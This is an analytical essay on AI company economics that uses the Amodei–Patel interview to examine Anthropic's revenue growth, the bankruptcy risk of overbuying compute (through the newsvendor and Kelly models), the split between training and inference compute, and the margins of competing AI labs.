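Amodei mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that helps explain why AI can greatly speed up coding without producing much more software. Speeding up one part of a job can save at most the time that part took. In an invented example, writing code is 40% of the work of releasing a program, and AI makes it three times as fast. The other 60%, in which people decide what to build, review and test it, and find somebody who wants it, takes as long as before. The whole job therefore takes about 73% of the original time, and the team can release about 36% more software.

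A shortage of new software would suggest a long delay before AI benefits the wider economy. But Anthropic charges for subscriptions and usage, so it earns money when a programmer uses Claude to write code, whether or not anyone releases the program. Amodei worried that revenue would arrive long after AI had the ability to do the work. If Patel was right about the missing software, Anthropic's revenue from coding arrived before much of the benefit to customers.

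Revenue of that kind is less secure, since a customer who sees little benefit will eventually spend less. Willison repeated an Axios story in which an anonymous consultant said a client had spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month because it had set no limits on employees' use. The client presumably set limits afterwards, but multiplying that month's spending by twelve would add $6 billion to a run rate, about an eighth of the $47 billion Anthropic announced that week.

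### Why 2026 can't settle the length of the delay

Anthropic earned this revenue from AI that falls short of a country of geniuses, so the period Amodei was worried about has not begun. The growth in revenue shows that customers can take up a useful product within months, but it also reflects the better models Anthropic kept releasing during the year. Measuring diffusion alone would require keeping the models the same and seeing whether sales kept rising, as in the commentator's imaginary pause, and no leading AI company is likely to try that.

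Programmers are also unusually easy to sell AI to, because they work on computers all day, are used to new tools, and can often test quickly whether code works. The rest of the economy, including hospitals and factories, will probably take longer to adopt it. Amodei said that robots might add "another year or two". He also worried that being close to people who know about AI could matter, so that growth might reach 50% a year in Silicon Valley and places with social ties to it but hardly change elsewhere.

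On the other hand, a country of geniuses could do much of the work needed to adopt it. It could prepare security reviews, rewrite old software and train staff. It could also, as Patel suggested, start its own companies, which would have no reluctant managers to persuade. Today's AI does a little of this, but nobody knows how much faster adoption would be if AI could do all of it.

Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion is about 0.16% of the $50 trillion that Patel estimated the world pays in wages. To reach $1 trillion by the end of 2029, Anthropic would have to grow about 2.2-fold a year, less than half its pace in the third quarter of 2026. But while companies can find $81 billion largely in their software and research budgets, many would probably have to use money they now spend on people to pay a single AI supplier $1 trillion.

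## Why buying too much compute could bankrupt the company

Amodei used the same figure of $1 trillion in his main example, but he put it at the end of 2027. He told Patel that Anthropic had started 2026 with about $10 billion of run-rate revenue. One more year of tenfold growth would bring it to $100 billion, and a second year to $1 trillion. Because data centers take so long to build, a company that expected this growth would have to order the compute almost immediately, committing to spend $1 trillion a year for five years starting at the end of 2027. If revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, "no hedge on earth" could stop the company from going bankrupt.

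He also mentioned two larger misses: fivefold growth instead of tenfold, and tenfold growth that comes a year late. The table adds ninefold and threefold growth. The last two columns are rough calculations that assume revenue keeps growing at the same pace after 2027 and the company pays only for compute.

| Growth from $10 billion | Run-rate revenue at the end of 2027 | Time until revenue covers the bill | Extra money needed until then |
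|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1 trillion | none | none |
| Ninefold a year | $810 billion | 5 weeks | $9 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | 10 months | $395 billion |
| Tenfold, a year late | $100 billion | 12 months | $610 billion |
| Threefold a year | $90 billion | 26 months | $1.4 trillion |

Reaching $800 billion would take growth of almost ninefold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would catch up with the compute bill in about five weeks, and the company would need roughly $10 billion to cover its losses until then, a third of what Anthropic had just raised. A $200 billion shortfall would therefore bankrupt the company only if growth had nearly stopped by then. It would then lose $200 billion a year, or $1 trillion over the life of the contract. Amodei had reason to fear such a slowdown, because another year of ninefold growth would take revenue past $7 trillion.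 He told Patel that the curve couldn't go on forever.

In the example, the company also spends a dollar on compute for each dollar of revenue it expects, which would leave nothing for salaries even if the forecast came true. A few minutes later, Amodei gave Patel a rough model in which $100 billion of compute supports $150 billion of revenue. At that ratio, $1 trillion of revenue needs about $667 billion of compute, which revenue of $800 billion would cover. But at any plausible margin, the company could not pay for its compute if growth was only fivefold or came a year late, because its revenue at the end of 2027 would be only $250 billion or $100 billion, respectively.

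Anthropic's later sales suggest that Amodei was right to refuse such an order. Its run rate was $81 billion in October and would reach roughly $480 billion at the end of 2027 if it kept growing at the third quarter's pace. A company that had ordered enough compute for $1 trillion in revenue would probably be heading for bankruptcy, even after ten months of growing faster than tenfold a year.

### The "cone of uncertainty"

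Amodei calls the range of revenues he has to plan for the "cone of uncertainty". It widens the further ahead he looks. He explained the idea in his DealBook interview of December 2025, where he called the choice of how much compute to buy a "real dilemma", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reported.

According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, a newsletter report on the event, Amodei expected Anthropic to end 2025 at $8–10 billion and didn't know whether it would reach $20 billion or $50 billion the next year. Starting from $9 billion, a second year of growth at the same rate would bring it to $44 billion in the low case or $278 billion in the high case. The high figure would then be more than six times the low one, up from 2.5 times after the first year. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion,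 above even the $50 billion figure.

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, gave a similar explanation in a May 2026 interview, according to the transcript in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. He said that very small changes in weekly or monthly growth compound into very different outcomes. In Amodei's example, tenfold growth a year is about 21% a month and ninefold is about 20%, yet the difference after two years is $190 billion.

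Anthropic's stated rule for choosing a point in the cone is cautious. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk* quotes Amodei as wanting to buy an amount that "we think we can pay for" even in the 10th percentile scenario, where there is only a one in ten chance of doing worse. The rule can still allow Anthropic to buy more compute than it would need to meet demand in that scenario. Amodei said that his margins determined how much buffer he had, and a made-up example shows why.

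Suppose $20 billion is the 10th percentile of a company's revenue forecast and each dollar of compute supports $1.50 of revenue, as in Amodei's rough model. If the company has no other costs, it can safely order $20 billion of compute, enough to serve $30 billion of revenue. If demand turns out to be $50 billion, it has to turn away $20 billion of business. At $2 of revenue per dollar of compute, it could serve $40 billion. It could also keep the lower margin, raise about $13 billion from investors, and order enough compute to serve the full $50 billion. So a company following Amodei's rule can buy more without becoming more optimistic if it has better margins or more cash.

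### The newsvendor model

Shops have long had the same problem with perishable goods. Economists call the standard version the newsvendor model, in which a newspaper seller decides each morning how many copies to buy without knowing how many customers will come, and can't sell the leftovers the next day. Compute is similar because nobody can store an unused hour of a chip's time.

Let *Cu* be the profit the seller loses on each copy too few and *Co* the loss on each copy left over. One more copy earns *Cu* if there is a customer for it and loses *Co* if there isn't. The seller should keep adding copies until the average gain from one more equals the average loss. This happens when the probability that demand doesn't exceed the order is

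*Cu* / (*Cu* + *Co*).

*Newsvendor Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimisation* (2022) gives the same formula with different letters. In Amodei's rough model, half of the compute serves customers, and each dollar of that half brings in $3. Buying a dollar too little of that compute therefore loses $2 of profit, and buying a dollar too much loses $1. The formula gives 2/3, so the company should order enough to meet demand two times out of three. This is more than the median forecast, which demand is equally likely to exceed or fall short of.

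Other assumptions give different answers. *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) includes a salvage value, the price the seller can still get for leftovers, which reduces *Co*. Running short can also cost more than the missed sale. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) warns that companies with too little capacity could drive users away and lose ground to competitors, including Chinese ones. The answer also depends on the margin. According to Kahn, Anthropic says it makes more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. The table applies the formula to each of these assumptions, with invented figures for the resale price and the cost of losing customers.

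| Assumption | *Cu* | *Co* | Percentile of demand to order for |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 of revenue per $1 of compute | $2 | $1 | 67th |
| The same, with leftovers resold at half price | $2 | $0.50 | 80th |
| The same, with $1 of lasting damage for each $1 of compute too few | $3 | $1 | 75th |
| $2 of revenue per $1 of compute | $1 | $1 | 50th |

None of these cases supports ordering less than the median, so Anthropic's margins can't explain Amodei's caution. An ordinary dislike of risk doesn't clearly explain it either. According to *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem* (2025), more risk-averse sellers should order less when stock is expensive, but they may sensibly order more when it is cheap. The basic model leaves out bankruptcy. A newspaper seller who buys too many copies can try again the next morning, but a company that can't pay for its data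 centers may go out of business.

### Adding the risk of bankruptcy

In an invented example, a company's customers have a 30% chance of needing $30 billion of compute next year, a 30% chance of needing $100 billion and a 40% chance of needing $300 billion. The company earns $3 of revenue on every dollar of compute they use and has to pay for everything it orders. The table gives its profit for each order size.

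| Compute ordered | Low demand (30%) | Middle demand (30%) | High demand (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $60 billion | $60 billion | $60 billion | $60 billion |
| $100 billion | –$10 billion | $200 billion | $200 billion | $137 billion |
| $300 billion | –$210 billion | $0 | $600 billion | $177 billion |

Under the newsvendor formula, the company should order $300 billion of compute, because $100 billion would be enough only 60% of the time, less than the two-thirds the formula requires. The $300 billion order also has the highest average profit. But suppose the company has $50 billion in the bank and can't raise more in a bad year. If it orders $300 billion, it has a 30% chance of losing $210 billion and going bankrupt. If it orders $100 billion, it can't lose more than $10 billion.

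The large order still earns $40 billion more on average. But bankruptcy would also cost the company all its later profits. If those are worth $400 billion today, a 30% chance of losing them costs $120 billion on average, three times the gain from the large order. This is the best argument for Amodei's position. He can make it while still expecting AI to be enormously profitable, and the more he expects the company to earn later, the more reason he has to avoid bankruptcy.

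The Kelly criterion leads to a similar answer for a company that places large orders year after year. Suppose a bet wins two times out of three and pays $2 of profit for each dollar staked. Someone who stakes everything each time doubles their money on average each round, so the average after five rounds is 32 times the starting amount. But they have only a 13% chance of having any money left. Under the Kelly criterion, they would stake half their money each time, which gives long-run growth of about 26% a round and never leaves them with nothing.

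In the example with three levels of demand, the Kelly order is about $90 billion, less than a third of the order with the highest average profit. If the company had twenty times as much of its own money, $1 trillion instead of $50 billion, the Kelly order would only roughly double, to about $174 billion.

The economist Paul Samuelson objected that the Kelly criterion maximizes long-run growth, which is only one thing a person might want. The criterion also requires knowing the odds, which nobody does for AI revenue. Gamblers often stake less than the full Kelly amount because they are unsure of the odds.

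The Kelly criterion can also lead to overbetting when applied one deal at a time. For a bet with a 50% chance of winning $2 per dollar staked, the Kelly stake is 25% of the bettor's money. If the payoff rises to $5 before the result is known, applying the criterion again adds another 22.5%, for a total of 47.5%. A bettor who had waited for the better payoff would have staked only 40%. A company that signs another compute contract whenever its sales forecast improves could similarly overcommit itself, even if each contract looks prudent at signing.

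### When buying too little is also fatal

All of this assumes that overbuying is much worse than underbuying, but Rao didn't make that distinction. He said that "if you buy too much compute, you go out of business," and that a company that buys too little can't serve its customers and isn't at the frontier, which is "the same thing." Patel raised a similar danger when he mentioned a competitor buying $1 trillion of compute. If one company took most of the market by being first, the others could lose everything by being careful, and a large gamble might be their best chance.

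Amodei doesn't expect that kind of market. He told Patel he thought there would be three or perhaps four leading companies, as in cloud computing, because entering the market costs so much but customers have no strong reason to all choose the same supplier. A company that buys too little compute in such a market loses sales and perhaps its lead, but it can order more the next year. Anthropic was short of compute for much of 2026, yet its revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter. That suggests a company can survive underbuying while demand for AI is growing quickly, though this might be harder if AI began to improve itself much faster at the company with the most compute.

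### Reselling the surplus

Amodei said that no hedge, meaning an arrangement that pays off if the main bet fails, could save a company that overbought on this scale. The simplest hedge would be to resell the compute, and one commentator on the interview objected that overbuying is fatal only if the company can't resell it for at least what it paid.

The resale price wouldn't have to be very high for the company to survive. In the example with three levels of demand, the company that ordered $300 billion would have $270 billion of unused compute if demand were low. With $50 billion in the bank, it would survive if it could resell that compute for about 59 cents on the dollar.

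Whether the company could get 59 cents depends on why demand was low. If its customers had left for a competitor, that competitor would need more compute and might take the spare capacity. SpaceX, for example, had spare capacity in 2026 and rented some of it to Anthropic. But Amodei was worried that powerful AI, or the revenue from it, would arrive a year or more late, which would hurt every AI company. Everyone who had ordered compute for 2027 would then have unused chips in the same year, and resale prices would probably fall furthest just when the company needed the money.

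Telecom companies collectively made a mistake of this kind in the late 1990s, when they laid far more fibre-optic cable than people needed. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) compares AI data centers with that cable, which eventually became useful, but often too late given how its owners had financed it. It also warns that a data center could become uneconomic before its owner has paid it off, if new chips arrive quickly or demand moves elsewhere.

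Chips also lose value faster than cable. Amodei expects new chips to arrive quickly and make older ones less valuable, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO*. A company that waited two years for demand to recover would be trying to sell two-year-old chips in competition with newer ones.

The company could use the surplus compute itself, since it can move chips between customers, research and its own staff. That would be better than leaving the chips idle and might produce a stronger model. But the company has to pay for the compute every month, and research brings in no cash until customers pay for the result.

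### Cancellation, advance sales and investors

A company could also ask for the right to cancel. If it could cancel $200 billion of the $300 billion order at 90 days' notice, and gave notice as soon as the year began badly, it would pay about $50 billion for that part. Its loss with low demand would fall from $210 billion to about $60 billion, so another $10 billion would save it from bankruptcy. With middle demand, it would make about $150 billion instead of breaking even.

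If the AI company can cancel, the data center owner bears the loss unless it finds another tenant, and in an industry-wide slump there might not be one. In this example, the right to cancel is worth about $90 billion on average to the AI company and costs an owner who can't find another tenant the same amount. Owners are therefore likely to charge a lot for this right or refuse to grant it. Some do grant it, including Elon Musk's xAI, which lets Anthropic cancel most of their deal at 90 days' notice. However, about 80% of the $518 billion reported in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* was non-cancellable or due regardless of use.

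An AI company can also protect itself by selling in advance. If customers sign contracts as long and as binding as its compute contracts, it no longer has to guess what they will buy. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering businesses discounts for non-cancellable multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. As of June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, which is less than it earned in the second quarter alone. Customers don't know how much AI they will want in 2029 either, and few will promise to pay for it without a large discount.

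The remaining protection is money from investors. Fortune reported that Anthropic's fundraising round in May 2026 raised $65 billion and valued the company at close to $1 trillion. That $65 billion would easily cover the gap in the ninefold case in the first table. But in the fivefold case the gap is about six times the amount raised, and in the case where growth comes a year late it is more than nine times that amount.

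Investors might still provide the money if they believed that revenue was only a year away. At a valuation of $1 trillion, selling $395 billion of new shares would leave the existing owners with about 72% of the company, which is painful but much better than bankruptcy. But that valuation depends on the same revenue growth. A company that had just missed its forecast by three-quarters would be worth far less, and its competitors might be asking the same investors for money. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* describes a similar danger, in which excess capacity causes markets to fall and puts smaller companies, such as independent AI labs, at risk.

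Raising money before a slump protects a company much better than hoping to raise it afterwards, and the other protections also work better when arranged in advance. They work well against one company's bad luck but poorly against an industry-wide delay, so Amodei was roughly right that hedges could not protect a company that ordered $1 trillion of compute a year. For a smaller order, a mix of cash, cancellable contracts and resale could cover a good part of the loss.

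### Whether anyone could sell $1 trillion of compute a year

Anthropic couldn't have placed the order in Amodei's example anyway. At his price of $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, $1 trillion a year would rent 67–100 gigawatts. Based on his forecast of what the industry would build, and counting older chips, the world would have 70–85 gigawatts of AI compute at the end of 2027. Anthropic would have needed nearly all of it.

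Amodei made this point himself about a larger figure. When he asked why Anthropic hadn't signed for $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027, his first answer was that "it can't be produced". Spread over five years, $10 trillion would rent 133–200 gigawatts of compute, roughly twice the world's supply.

Financing would have been just as hard. At about $50 billion a gigawatt, the data center owners would have had to spend $3–5 trillion on construction before receiving the first payment. By Ma's figures, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together planned as much as $520 billion of capital spending in 2026. Anthropic's shareholders can't lose more than they put in, so the owners and their lenders would have borne most of the loss if the company had failed, and they would have been foolish to agree.

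Overbuying is still dangerous despite these limits, but the order that ruins a company would probably be a smaller one, which suppliers are willing to sign and investors are still optimistic about. An order of $100 billion a year, a tenth of the one in Amodei's example, would still have bankrupted a company with Anthropic's February 2026 revenue if that revenue had stopped growing.

### Whether to buy somewhat more

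The trillion-dollar example is a good answer to Patel's question about why Anthropic didn't want the biggest data center it could get. It is much less useful for understanding the decision Anthropic actually faced. Nobody was about to sell Anthropic $1 trillion of compute a year, but it could probably have ordered another gigawatt or two.

With rough numbers, the choice looks close. If an extra gigawatt costs $12 billion a year and each dollar of compute used brings in $3 of revenue, the company makes a profit of $24 billion a year if customers use all of it and loses $12 billion if nobody does. If those two outcomes are equally likely, the expected gain is $6 billion. The company has to weigh that gain against the added risk of bankruptcy. At Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion, each percentage point of added risk is an expected loss of $3.8 billion, so the gigawatt is worth ordering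 if it adds less than about 1.6 percentage points.

Reasonable people could disagree about whether one more gigawatt would bankrupt Anthropic. Even threefold growth would have taken its revenue run rate from $14 billion in February to $42 billion by early 2027, and the gigawatt's $12 billion cost is less than a third of that. A company with few other commitments could have afforded it. But Anthropic had already ordered a great deal of compute, so the danger depends on how close its existing bills would bring it to failure in a bad year. Amodei knew those figures, which Patel didn't have. The calculation also leaves out the last four years of a five-year contract, when the gigawatt could become more useful as demand grows or less useful as the chips age.

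Amodei said that a company in this position ends up "supporting hundreds of billions, not trillions". That could mean $200 billion or $900 billion, and the bankruptcy calculation is very different for those two amounts. In November 2026, Anthropic owed far less than either, with $70.7 billion due over the following 12 months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is about a fourteenth of the yearly bill in Amodei's example.

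Anthropic seems to have become more willing to buy compute as its revenue grew. In December 2025, Amodei talked about being safe in the 10th percentile. In May 2026, according to Sozai's transcript, Rao said the company wanted to "range towards the top end of these outcomes". Its run rate had grown about fivefold in between, and investors had given it another $30 billion in February, so it could afford to be wrong by a larger amount.

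## How compute is divided between training and customers, and why that decides profit

Anthropic had told investors that it expected to be profitable from 2028. Patel found this odd, because the country of geniuses might arrive that same year, and a company that had just built one should want to spend everything it earned on a bigger one. Amodei replied that a profit in this industry doesn't mean a company has stopped investing. He said that because a company buys data centers before it knows how many customers will come, it makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it.

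### A year with $100 billion of compute

Amodei explained this with invented round numbers. A company pays $100 billion for a year's compute. It uses half for inference, which brings in $150 billion of revenue, and half for training. Before any other costs, it makes a profit of $50 billion.

The company chose the size of its compute bill a year or two earlier, so it can now change only how it divides the chips. Amodei said that demand determines the split. Customers get the compute they pay for, and training gets the rest. The table uses his prices with different revenue figures.

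| Revenue | Compute for customers | Compute for training | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | –$10 billion |
| $100 billion | $33 billion | $67 billion | $0 |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |
| $300 billion | $100 billion | $0 | $200 billion |

Every extra $3 of revenue uses $1 of compute that would otherwise have gone to training. Since the company has to pay for that compute either way, the whole $3 adds to profit. But a very profitable year leaves little compute for training the next model. At $300 billion of revenue, the company would have no compute left for training and would soon fall behind its competitors. When revenue is low, it loses money but can train a stronger model. Amodei called this a "hellish demand prediction problem".

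Amodei's claim about underestimating and overestimating demand is a little too strong. In his own example, a company that forecasts demand perfectly makes a $50 billion profit, and it loses money only if revenue falls more than a third below the forecast. He made the same point later in the conversation, telling Patel that a company that predicted demand exactly would be profitable every year. Forecasting errors raise or lower profit from its normal level, which is positive only if serving customers earns enough to pay for the training.

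Amodei gave the condition for this, which is that the share of compute spent on training has to be smaller than the gross margin. If *C* is the compute bill, *m* the gross margin and *s* the training share, then

profit = *C* × (*m* − *s*) / (1 − *m*).

In his example, $150 billion of revenue costs $50 billion to serve, so the gross margin is two-thirds, and half of the compute goes to training. If the margin fell to one-half, the profit would disappear.

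In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) compare Anthropic to an airline that has to pay for its leased planes whether or not the seats are full. Anthropic typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so most of its costs for the next few months are fixed, and a change in sales quickly changes its profit. The company went from an operating profit to an operating loss between the second and third quarters of 2026. The comparison leaves out that Anthropic can use spare compute to train its next model, whereas an airline gets nothing from an empty seat once the plane takes off.

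### How each model can make money while the company loses it

Patel pointed out that there were already three leading AI companies and none was making a profit. Amodei answered with a different example. A company spends $1 billion training a model one year. The next year the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so over its life it earns $2 billion. But in that second year the company also spends $10 billion training the next model, so it loses $7 billion.

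Amodei gave an earlier version of this example to John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, on the podcast Cheeky Pint. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes that version. In it, a model costs $100 million to train in 2023 and earns $200 million in 2024, while the company spends $1 billion on its successor.

The company loses $7 billion even if it predicts demand perfectly, because it has chosen to make the next model ten times as expensive. It also spends $10 billion of its $11 billion compute budget, or 91%, on training, although Amodei told Patel that companies would not settle at 90%. He reconciled the two examples by saying that the $7 billion loss applies now, while training budgets are growing very fast, and the even split applies later, once they have levelled off.

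A company can make a profit while its training budgets are still growing. If every model earns four times what it cost to train, and running it takes a quarter of that revenue, the company has three times the model's training cost left to spend on training the next one. It breaks even if training budgets triple each year and makes a profit if they grow more slowly. Amodei thought their growth would have to slow eventually, because compute was tripling every year and he didn't expect the economy to grow by more than 10–20% a year.

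Patel objected to treating each model as a separate business. He said a company that stopped training would keep its profits for about two months, then lose its margins because it no longer had the best model. The cost of training the next model is therefore part of the cost of staying in business.

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, tested the claim on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August to December 2025. They estimated that OpenAI took in about $6 billion in those four months and spent about $4 billion on inference, including inference for free ChatGPT users. Salaries, marketing and administration used up nearly all of the remaining $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch, and GPT-5 fell far short of earning that back. GPT-5 was the main model for only four months partly because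 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three, which supports Patel's objection.

Sevilla and colleagues admit that any method of assigning research costs to a single model is arbitrary, since much of the work on GPT-5 will also help its successors. Comparing whole years gives Amodei's argument more support. By Sevilla and colleagues' figures, OpenAI's revenue in 2025 exceeded its inference costs by about $4.3 billion. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024. The 2025 surplus would have covered most of that compute spending but left nothing to pay researchers.

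### Whether planning for profit means buying too little

Patel concluded from the $100 billion example that if Anthropic was predicting a profit, it must be "systematically underinvesting in compute". Amodei disagreed, saying he meant only that demand was hard to predict and that the 2028 date was the company's best attempt at a forecast for investors. He said Anthropic might even be profitable in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough.

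But Patel's conclusion follows quite closely from Amodei's own rule, which is to buy only as much compute as Anthropic could pay for in the 10th percentile scenario. If the money has to come from revenue, a company following this rule breaks even in that scenario and makes a profit nine times out of ten. It will usually wish later that it had bought more.

The purchases may still have been sensible. Someone who leaves early for the airport usually waits at the gate, but leaving early is still right if missing the flight would be bad enough. One commentator on the interview similarly argued that Anthropic would be underinvesting with hindsight, but not necessarily at the time it placed its orders. On this view, Anthropic makes a profit largely because it limits its compute purchases for fear of bankruptcy.

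### Diminishing returns to training

Patel also objected that Amodei was treating the 50% of compute for training as a constant. If more training speeds up progress, Patel argued, a company that believes in AI should raise that share and give up the profit.

Amodei answered that the returns to training are logarithmic. Every doubling of training compute adds about the same amount to a model's ability, so each step costs twice as much as the one before. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion of training compute improves a model about as much as going from $50 billion to $100 billion. He had said earlier in the interview that scores on mathematics contests and other tasks rise this way as companies train models for longer.

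Raising the training share from 50% to 70% multiplies training compute by 1.4, which is about half a doubling. If training budgets triple every year, the company would reach that level in under four months even without the change. The change also takes $20 billion of compute away from customers, which cuts revenue by $60 billion and turns a $50 billion profit into a $10 billion loss. Amodei suggested that the company might benefit more from using the $20 billion to serve customers or hire better engineers. He expected the training share to vary rather than stay at exactly 50%, but thought it would remain well away from both 5% and 95%.

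Patel replied that "diminishing returns on a genius could be quite high". A small improvement in an AI's ability, as measured by tests, could be worth a lot of money if it lets the AI run a research project without help.

Suppose the price customers will pay for an hour of inference is proportional to *T*^*k*, where *T* is the compute used for training and *k* measures how much customers value a better model. If the company can sell all the inference it has, its revenue is proportional to *s*^*k* × (1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of compute used for training. Revenue is largest when *s* = *k*/(1 + *k*).

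| If doubling training compute | *k* | The best training share is |
|---|---|---|
| raises the price by 19% | 0.25 | 20% |
| raises the price by 41% | 0.5 | 33% |
| doubles the price | 1 | 50% |
| raises the price eightfold | 3 | 75% |

Even a 50% share for training is the best choice only if customers would pay twice as much for a model trained with twice the compute. That is already a high return, and if the returns in money were as weak as Amodei made them sound, 50% would be too much. Patel's position requires a higher return still. For a company to devote three-quarters of a fixed amount of compute to training, each doubling of training compute would have to multiply the price by eight. That might happen once, when AI first becomes able to do a whole job, but it is hard to believe it would happen at every doubling.

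### Buying twice as much and training with most of it

The commentator who discussed hindsight also proposed a way around this trade-off. A company could buy twice as much compute, use 75% of it for training, and raise money from investors to cover the loss. In Amodei's example, the company would spend $200 billion on compute, with $150 billion of that going to training instead of $50 billion. It would still serve its customers with the other $50 billion and bring in $150 billion in revenue, so it would lose $50 billion a year instead of making $50 billion.

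This objection is stronger than Patel's because the company doesn't have to turn any customers away. Spending an extra $100 billion a year triples its training compute, which at the industry's pace is like having next year's model a year early. Under the same assumption about prices, revenue would have to rise from $150 billion to $250 billion to cover the extra spending. Each doubling of training compute would then have to raise prices by about 38%, which is much easier to believe than an eightfold increase.

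The plan has two problems. Competitors could follow the same plan, and customers won't pay much extra for a model no better than its rivals. The plan also makes losses much larger in a bad year. If revenue is only $90 billion, a company that bought $100 billion of compute loses $10 billion, while one that bought $200 billion loses $110 billion.

It is less clear whether investors would cover such losses. Amodei said that a company can't use all its compute for training, because without revenue it couldn't raise money or sign contracts for the next year's compute. The commentator mentioned Safe Superintelligence, a research company that has raised money without a product, but agreed that Amodei was probably right in practice.

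Anthropic had no trouble raising money in 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion on hand, enough to cover more than two years of losses at $50 billion a year, or one year with a loss of $110 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) also concluded from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. In February, however, Anthropic had only just raised $30 billion, which an annual loss of $50 billion would have used up in about seven months. So the commentator's plan was much more realistic by the autumn than when Amodei and Patel spoke.

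### Why a few companies might keep their margins

All of Amodei's examples assume that a company can charge well above the cost of running its models. But if several companies sold identical models and each could serve every customer, they would undercut one another until the price barely covered that cost, leaving no money for training.

Amodei expects something closer to a Cournot equilibrium, in which each company decides how much to produce, taking its competitors' output as given, and the price settles at the level that sells the total. A company that produces more lowers the price of everything it sells, so each one stops increasing output before the price falls to cost.

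In an invented example, a unit of AI work costs $1 to serve, the most any customer would pay for it is $9, and demand rises steadily as the price falls. With *n* identical companies, the price is (9 + *n*)/(*n* + 1) dollars. A monopoly would charge $5 and three companies would charge $3, which happens to match the revenue per dollar of inference in Amodei's example. The price would be $2.60 with four companies and about $1.73 with ten.

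The theory fits an industry in which companies have to order capacity long in advance. It also implies that the companies together buy less compute than they would if they sold at cost, a quarter less when there are three of them. They would have this reason to underbuy even if demand were certain and they faced no risk of bankruptcy.

Amodei expects high entry costs to limit the industry to three or four companies. Those costs would also protect the companies' margins. He said a newcomer might have to risk $100 billion and match the existing companies' skills, and its arrival would reduce the profits that attracted it. He added that AI models differ more than cloud services do, even within coding, so customers can't treat them as interchangeable.

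Patel doubted that the margins would last. He said that a company can charge only for how much better its model is than the alternative, and that few technologies spread as quickly as advances in AI research. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, says that many businesses use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and move work between them as new versions come out. Amodei said his argument could fail if AI could build new AI models by itself, because anyone might then be able to make one. But he thought that every other industry would then lose its protection from competitors too.

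Cournot's theory also doesn't show that AI companies would make a profit. It explains why they can charge more than the cost of inference, but Amodei said they would also compete to increase their research budgets. With a gross margin of two-thirds, they would make no profit if that competition pushed training's share of compute up to two-thirds.

### How AI companies have divided their compute

The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, which works mostly from company accounts and press reports. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) found that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's projected spending on research compute was about $9 billion in 2025, and Sevilla and colleagues put its spending on inference at about $8.8 billion. Epoch AI based its estimates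 for Anthropic, which it called somewhat speculative, on reports that the company had spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and had a gross margin of 40%. Its figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller AI companies, come from the documents they published when they listed their shares in January 2026.

The last column of the table is a rough gross margin that counts only the cost of compute.

| Company and period | Research and training compute | Inference compute | Research share | Gross margin |
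|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 51% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $9 billion | $8.8 billion | 51% | 33% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | 40% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 28% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 67% |

Amodei's 50% figure was therefore about right for OpenAI in 2025 and a little low for Anthropic. The two smaller companies used a larger share of their compute for research, about four-fifths at MiniMax and nearly all of it at Z.ai, as expected for companies with few customers. OpenAI's research share fell by more than twenty percentage points in a year as its sales grew.

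But the margins he assumed were too high for 2025. In every row, the research share is larger than the gross margin, so by his condition every company lost money even before paying its staff. He did tell Patel that his example described where the industry was heading "in a year or two".

Most of the spending on what Amodei called training goes on experiments and other development work. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* shows this by comparing what companies spend on research compute with the cost of the runs that produce the models they release. If customers use more compute than a company expected, it may be able to postpone some experiments and still finish the model it is training, but it will have fewer results to use in the next one.

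Anthropic's margins had improved greatly by 2026. The company tracks its revenue per dollar of compute, and Forlini reports that it is trying to raise this ratio. In Amodei's example the ratio is 1.5. Sacra calculates that it was 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 in the third. Sacra warns that the ratio isn't a gross margin, because the compute includes research.

It does set a minimum for the gross margin, though. If Anthropic had used all its compute for customers in the second quarter, it would still have kept 52% of its revenue after paying for that compute. It was certainly using some for research, so the true margin must have been higher. Amodei's assumption of a gross margin above 50% had therefore come true within months of the interview. The same calculation gives a minimum of 42% for the third quarter, when Anthropic was renting a lot of expensive short-term compute.

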